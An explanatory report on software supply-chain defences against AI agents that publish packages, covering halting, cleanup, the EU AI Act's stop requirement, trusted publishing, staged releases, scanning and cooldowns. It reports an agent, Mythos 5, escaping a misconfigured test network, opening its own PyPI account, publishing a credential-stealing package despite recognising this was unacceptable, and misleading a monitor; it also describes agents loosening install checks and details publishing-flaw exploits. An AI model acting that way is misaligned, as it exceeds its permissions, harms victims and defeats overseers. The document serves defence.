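Quick detection leads to a halt only if someone who can stop the agent hears about it. PyPI quickly detected and blocked mlflow-ui, which limited the number of victims. But this didn't lead anyone to halt Mythos 5, which went on into the security company's database and made the outcome worse for that victim. An alert from PyPI could have helped only if PyPI had known whose agent it was, and it couldn't reliably tell that from the account.

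### What cleanup needs besides a halt

Withdrawing a release requires control of the account that owns it, and an operator may not know that the account exists. Mythos 5 opened its own PyPI account using a disposable email address. The agent in the British tests also created its own GitHub account, according to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes.

Halting an agent can make such an account harder to recover. If the operator shuts down and wipes the agent's machine, the only copy of the password may be lost. The operator could request a password reset, but the registry would email it to the agent's inbox, which the operator may not be able to open either. It is therefore better to stop the agent and save its files before deleting the machine.

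Other agents can also make use of an abandoned account. In the British tests, halting only the first agent would have left in place the accounts and instructions that later agents reused.

Without access to the account, the operator depends on the registry or code host to remove what the agent published. PyPI removed mlflow-ui without Anthropic's help, and Anthropic later sent PyPI technical details that could help identify traces of the attack. The UK institute needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there. A registry may take longer to remove a release that looks harmless, especially if the person asking can't prove a connection to the account.

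Halting the agent or taking down the package does not notify the victims. Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three affected organisations when it published its report on 30 July, but has since reached all of them. With mlflow-ui, the operator could identify victims more easily than the registry could, because the package reported back to an address the model had set up. PyPI could see downloads, but a download count doesn't show whose credentials the code has stolen.

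Anthropic didn't name the security company, so several people asked whether it was StepSecurity, which also scans packages (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*). StepSecurity had received no notice but didn't want to rely on that, so it asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that it wasn't affected. Withholding a victim's name protects the victim, but other companies that might be affected then need a way to check.

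Cleanup also requires a record of what the agent uploaded, where it sent data and which accounts it opened. Anthropic had kept its transcripts but had difficulty finding the relevant ones. Its July review covered 141,006 runs but missed the set containing the January incident. A later, wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second check. An operator that keeps no transcripts might never find an upload like this unless an outsider reports it.

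The public record may be unreliable as well. In the myNetwork case, someone who looked only at the posts the agent had edited could have missed what it was trying to do. A separate log that the agent can't change is much better evidence.

### When automatic reversal does harm

An operator could try to make halting more effective by automatically deleting everything the agent has published. This would have been reasonable for mlflow-ui, which was malicious and had no legitimate users, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that maintains software people rely on.

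Suppose an agent maintains the Python version of B for its developer. On Monday it publishes 0.0.5, which fixes the leap-year bug. By Thursday, A requires 0.0.5 or later and hundreds of projects have installed it. A monitor then halts the agent over suspicious activity in an unrelated task, and the cleanup software deletes all the week's releases. Anyone who tries to do a fresh install of A now gets an error, much as Babel's users did after left-pad was removed.

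The halt in this example may have been justified, but the deletion wasn't, because nothing was wrong with 0.0.5. The damage would also be hard to repair, because the developer would need PyPI's help to restore 0.0.5 or have to publish the same code as 0.0.6. npm would probably have refused the deletion because A depends on B.

If 0.0.5 contains an ordinary bug, yanking it and publishing a corrected release usually serves users better than deleting it. But the halted agent can't write the correction, and the developer may know less about the latest code than the agent did. If the mistake is harmless, it may be better to let the agent prepare the correction and have a person approve it than to halt the agent immediately. That would be unwise if the agent had published malware, because it might do so again.

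Automatic deletion would also make the monitor a target for attackers. Anyone who tricked it into raising an alarm could get a popular package deleted without stealing its publishing token. Deletion might also remove the most accessible copy of the code just when investigators needed it.

A safer automatic response would revoke the agent's publishing tokens, save its records and report the suspected releases to the registry. The operator can issue new tokens after a false alarm, and PyPI's staff can lift a quarantine. A person can then examine the release and its dependents before deciding whether to delete it. This process takes longer than automatic deletion, which matters if the release is stealing passwords, so registries need to handle such reports quickly.

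### What EU law requires of a stop function

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 1 of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The text of paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, includes two powers that bear on a published release:

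- Under point (d), the people overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".
- Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says these uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. The rules for AI used as a safety component in products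 covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

An agent probably isn't high-risk just because it writes and publishes software. The stop requirement may therefore never apply to many agents that can publish packages, although it could apply to one that a company uses for a listed purpose.

Even for a high-risk system, point (e) applies to the system, not to copies of what it has produced. Halting "in a safe state" could still mean more than switching the system off. Suppose an agent is publishing new versions of five packages that work only with one another, and someone presses the stop button after the third. Users may then install a mix of old and new versions that doesn't work. A careful designer might make the agent finish the set or warn users before it stops, but the paragraph doesn't specify whether a safe state includes the condition of other people's software.

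The power in point (d) to reverse an output comes closer to covering a published release. A manager can reverse an employment system's rejection of an applicant. Similarly, the person overseeing an agent can perhaps delete its release from the registry if they control the account. But Article 14 governs how developers design AI systems, and no design can give the operator control over a stranger's mirror or build server. A developer could probably meet the stop requirement with a button that halts the agent at once but leaves its package on PyPI.

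## What can stop a bad release before it spreads?

Nobody can recall a release once other people have copied it, so the best time to stop a bad one is before the upload. After that, the registry can delay making it available, and an installer can skip it.

### Keeping an agent from publishing

Most agents that write software never need to publish it. If B's developer uses an agent, the agent can change the code, run the tests and propose a release, while a separate build workflow does the upload. The agent then has no publishing token to misuse or leak. This protection only works if the agent can't edit the workflow or read the build server's secrets, since either would let it publish anyway.

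Withholding a token wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, which opened its own PyPI account. But it limits such an agent to package names that nobody else owns, and packages under those names usually have few users.

Limiting which hosts an agent can reach can also stop it from publishing. An agent that installs Python packages needs pypi.org and the server that stores the files, but uploads go to a different address, upload.pypi.org. A proxy that allows only the first two lets the agent install packages but not upload them, even if it has a valid token. npm is harder to restrict this way because uploads and downloads share one address, so the proxy has to tell them apart by the type of request.

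Such limits fail when someone misconfigures them, as happened with the test network that Mythos 5 escaped. Trying to open upload.pypi.org from the agent's machine before the task began would have revealed the mistake in seconds. An agent may also get around the limits through a permitted service. For example, if it can push code to a GitHub repository with a workflow that publishes packages, it can publish without contacting the registry itself.

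The agent can rehearse a release on a private registry, such as Verdaccio running on the company's server. It publishes B 0.0.5 there, installs it in an empty project and runs A's tests. This catches a missing file or a wrong version range before any outsider sees it. A rehearsal is much less effective against malware, which can stay inactive during a test. If the agent's settings point to the public registry by mistake, the rehearsal publishes the package publicly.

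If a person has to approve the release, the approval should cover the exact files that will be published. Reviewers usually read a proposed change to the source code, but users install the packed tarball, which may contain extra files. One such file was the source map that exposed Claude Code's source. An agent could also change something between the approval and the upload. The workflow can prevent both problems by packing the tarball and computing its hash before the review. The reviewer then examines that tarball, and the workflow uploads it only if the hash still matches. The reviewer can save time by comparing the tarball with the previous release's, because usually only a few files differ.

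### The agent's own judgement

Evidence from Mythos 5 suggests that simpler safeguards, such as telling an agent not to publish or trusting it to recognise a harmful upload, may not be enough. The model went ahead with an upload after recognising that a real one would be unacceptable, and in Anthropic's reruns, reminders of the task's scope soon lost much of their effect.

An instruction is still worth writing because it takes little effort and probably prevents honest misunderstandings, such as an agent running `npm publish` because it thinks finishing the job includes releasing the result. But an agent that has misjudged its situation will misapply the instruction too. Newer models may well judge better, but their operators still can't tell in advance when the models will be wrong. A proxy that blocks uploads works the same way whatever the agent believes, so the agent's judgement should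 supplement such a check rather than replace it.

A second AI model could read the tarball before a person does. This seems more promising if that model sees only the files, because an agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer, as one misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Accounts and tokens

npm has added more checks than PyPI or RubyGems in the past year. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

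| Check | npm | PyPI | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | The default for publishing, but some tokens can skip it | Required for every account | Required for owners of the most popular packages |
| Trusted publishing | Available | Available | Available |
| Staged release that a person approves | Optional | None known | None known |
| Scanning before anyone can install | Yes | None known | None known |

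In November 2025 npm abolished an older type of token. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) explains that new tokens with permission to publish require a second factor by default, and that existing ones last at most 90 days. Owners can still create tokens that skip the second factor.

According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), npm granular access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings. Previously, a thief could use one stolen token to create others and keep access after the first was revoked. But for now the tokens can still publish directly, which is enough for a worm like Shai-Hulud to spread.

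A second factor can also fail if the maintainer types a one-time code into a convincing fake login page. According to GitHub, since June 2026 npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a takeover. This might have helped the maintainer of chalk and debug, but only if the attacker had done one of those two things.

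Limits on new accounts are less developed. PyPI's refusal to accept many email providers only delayed Mythos 5, and RubyGems' pause on registrations also kept out honest newcomers. A milder rule would let a new account publish only a few packages a day. This would have slowed the publication of the more than 2,000 packages, unless the agents had opened hundreds of accounts. It would not have stopped mlflow-ui, which was a single package, and an attacker can avoid the limit by opening accounts months before using them.

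### Trusted publishing

Suppose B's developer sets up trusted publishing by telling npm that only the workflow file release.yml in the GitHub repository datefan/b may publish B. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository. npm checks the token and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

This would have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because the compromised security scanner would have found no permanent PyPI credential on the build server. But a compromised scanner running inside the publishing workflow could request its own credential.

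GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) described the new credentials as ones that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". In 2026 attackers got round this several times by making the trusted workflow publish malware for them:

- On 11 May a worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that an outside researcher caught it within 20 minutes.
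- On 1 June attackers published more than 30 infected packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. They never touched the protected main branch.
- On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that any GitHub user could start the project's release workflow by commenting "npm publish" on a proposed change. The workflow then ran the stranger's code while it had permission to request publishing credentials.

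The Red Hat packages also had valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built them. The record was accurate, but provenance shows only where a package came from, not whether its code is safe.

Even so, trusted publishing improves on stored tokens, which a thief can use from anywhere until they expire. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, called npm's version promising but not yet ready for critical packages. Socket pointed out that authors can't use it for a package's first release, so they need another credential for that. An agent that publishes under a new package name therefore doesn't go through this check.

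### The flaw disclosed in October 2026

npm's version also had a flaw that let a stranger publish someone else's package without stealing anything or tampering with the owner's workflow. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how researchers at the company Bloom Security found it.

npm identified the trusted repository by its name. Suppose B's developer renames the GitHub account datefan to dateworks and forgets to update npm. The name datefan is now free. A stranger registers it, creates a repository called b, adds a workflow file called release.yml and receives a credential to publish B. GitHub's identity tokens also contain permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, which would have revealed the change, but npm didn't check them.

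Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That is an average of fewer than 700 each, and some of those downloads probably came from mirrors and scanners. The count left out names that GitHub had permanently retired. GitHub does this when an account changes its name or closes, if people had copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before. The most popular packages were therefore probably less exposed, though something important may depend on even an obscure one.

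Bloom tested the attack on packages and repositories it controlled. It is unknown whether anyone else used the attack. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until 2 October. Bloom says six of its messages in between went unanswered.

Under the new rule, a trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours if nobody has published with it. The Hacker News also reported this change in *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether configurations that had published before the change were also tied to that identity, so an owner who has ever renamed or moved a repository should delete the old configuration and create a new one.

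### Staged releases

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that, with staged publishing, the workflow uploads the finished tarball to a queue, so the maintainer's approval applies to the exact files that users will get. The developer can also limit B's trusted workflow to staging, and npm will then reject its attempts to publish directly. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends this limit, and direct publishing is now off unless the owner switches it on.

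Mandatory staging would probably have stopped all three attacks listed above. TanStack's maintainers, for example, would have found 84 versions in the queue that none of them had prepared.

Staging is optional, however. A package can have several trusted publishing configurations, and npm accepts a release that matches any of them, so one forgotten configuration that allows direct publishing lets a release skip staging. The person approving should also use a device that the agent can't control, because an agent with access to the maintainer's browser and second factor could approve its own release.

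People who approve releases can also be deceived. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes the same argument about trusted publishing. The maintainer of myNetwork refused the malicious change only after a stranger's warning.

Approval also becomes routine when an agent publishes often. If an agent prepares 20 releases a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the maintainer would need five hours a day to review them. After a few weeks of harmless releases, the maintainer would probably start approving them at a glance. Combining the work into one weekly release would leave only one set of changes to review, but fixes would come out more slowly. Maintainers could also reserve full reviews for releases that add a dependency, an installation script or a new web address. Attackers would then try to make their changes look minor,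 so popular packages should probably also need a second person's approval.

### Scanning before anyone can install

Since July 2026 npm has scanned each new release before making it available. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes but sometimes takes 15 or more. npm then publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Legitimate security tools can look like malware, so their developers have to declare what the package does and include a file explaining its purpose.

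OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, doubts that people can review hundreds of detections a day in five minutes each. It concludes that npm must now be blocking releases automatically, which npm had earlier considered too risky because of false alarms. Both claims can be true if npm clears most releases in five minutes and holds only a few for longer.

False alarms are a problem, though. npm received about 100,000 releases a week in 2021, or roughly 14,000 a day. If one in a thousand is malicious and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff get about 14 malicious releases and 140 harmless ones to review every day. At the lower error rate that Toda and Mori measured for their AI agents, there would be about 11 harmless ones.

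Scanning also misses some malware. The ten malicious versions of 28 August came out a month after npm announced the scans, and a known worm got past them in September.

The waiting period also has a drawback for honest authors, because npm doesn't let them unpublish or deprecate a release while the scan is running. If B's developer notices a leaked password one minute after uploading 0.0.2, they have to wait for npm to make the file public before removing it, and a fast mirror may copy it first. Letting authors cancel a release during the scan would give them a rare chance to withdraw it completely.

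PyPI doesn't appear to have a similar hold. Holding mlflow-ui for 20 minutes while outside scanners examined it would have protected ordinary users, but not the company that lost its credentials, because its own scanner ran the code.

### Cooldowns

If a bad release gets past the registry, a cooldown can still keep it off a user's machine. With a three-day cooldown, a build on Thursday morning gets the newest version of B that was already available on Monday morning.

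pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added such a setting in 2025, and Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* covers npm's equivalent. The Python installer uv has an option called `exclude-newer`, and pip has `--uploaded-prior-to`. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found that cooldowns had appeared in more tools than any other new feature that summer, including Bundler, the usual installer for Ruby projects.

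Most of these settings are optional. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), but this delays only the updates it proposes. A project without a lockfile still gets the newest release from a plain `npm install`.

In the earlier worked example, 600 of a package's 1,000 dependents accept new releases and rebuild once a day on average. With a cooldown of c days, a project can install the bad release only during the last T − c days of the exposure window, and not at all if T is shorter than c:

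expected dependents reached = D × f × (1 − e^(−r × max(0, T − c)))

The middle column of the table assumes that half of the 600 projects use a three-day cooldown.

| Exposure window | No cooldown | Half use a cooldown | All use a cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| 72 hours | 570 | 285 | 0 |
| 96 hours | 589 | 484 | 379 |
| 7 days | 599 | 594 | 589 |

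A cooldown therefore works very well against a release that the registry removes within three days, but hardly at all against one that stays up for a week. It would have protected users from LiteLLM's bad releases and the hijacked versions of chalk and debug, but done almost nothing about fabrice, which stayed on PyPI for more than three years.

The cooldown setting can also fail without warning. Nesbitt mentions a report on an attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool, in which an old copy of pnpm didn't recognise the setting and ignored it. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

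### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

The table assumes that cooldowns don't change the exposure window. Critics argue that they do, because if nobody installs a release for three days, nobody notices that it is malicious, and the cooldown only delays the attack by three days.

Security companies can find malware before it has any victims, because they install or read new packages as soon as they appear. For example, PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui within minutes, although only scanners are thought to have run it. Scanners don't need a cooldown, because they are supposed to run suspicious code in an isolated environment.

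Users do help detect bad releases, as McMahon did with LiteLLM, so detection would probably be somewhat slower without them. But PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours, so detection could have taken 28 times as long before a user with a three-day cooldown was at risk. Some people will also keep installing new releases immediately, whatever the default is.

Attackers can adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first few days, which would defeat a scanner that only runs the package and watches what happens. But the hidden code would still be in the tarball, where a scanner that reads files has three days to find it. Delayed malware therefore seems to be a much better reason to fund scanners than to avoid cooldowns.

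### Urgent fixes

A cooldown delays fixes as well as malware. If B 0.0.3 fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already using, a project that rebuilds every day may stay exposed for three more days. This delay matters more for a fast-moving company with a public website than for projects without Dependabot, which typically take months to adopt a fix anyway.

Tools with a cooldown usually exempt security updates. Dependabot's security updates skip it, and Nesbitt reports that Renovate, a similar tool, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can also lift it when a relevant advisory appears. The exemption depends on someone having written an advisory, so a fix that a maintainer quietly includes in an ordinary release is still delayed.

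An attacker could also try to abuse an exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. The exemption should therefore depend on an advisory that someone other than the package's owner has checked. A person can always override the cooldown for one release after reading what changed.

### Lockfiles, installation scripts and agents that install

A cooldown works well with a lockfile because it limits which releases a lockfile update can bring in. Installers have also become stricter about hashes. According to Nesbitt, pnpm now stops if a downloaded file doesn't match the lockfile, and rejects lockfile entries that have no hash.

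The last check is whether the package may run code during installation. npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default, which would have stopped mogodb's script. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that even with scripts disabled, a dependency fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a program of the attacker's choice. npm 12 therefore also refuses Git dependencies unless the user allows them. The malware in chalk and debug would have got past these restrictions because it was in the packages' ordinary code.

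These settings matter more as agents do more of the installing. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Nobody is likely to review 350 installations a month by hand. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed to attack by the npm flaw, though that package was not necessarily malicious.

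An agent can also weaken the checks without meaning any harm. If an installation fails because a script is blocked or a release is too new, the agent may approve the script or shorten the cooldown to finish its task. Any agent that can edit package.json can change npm's list of approved scripts.

Enforcing the rules outside the agent's machine is safer. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall for its enterprise customers. The firewall sits between agents or build servers and the registries, checks downloads against known malware and can apply a cooldown. Each machine has to be set up to use it, so the company also needs to block direct connections to the registries. Otherwise, an agent whose download fails can fetch the same package directly from npm.
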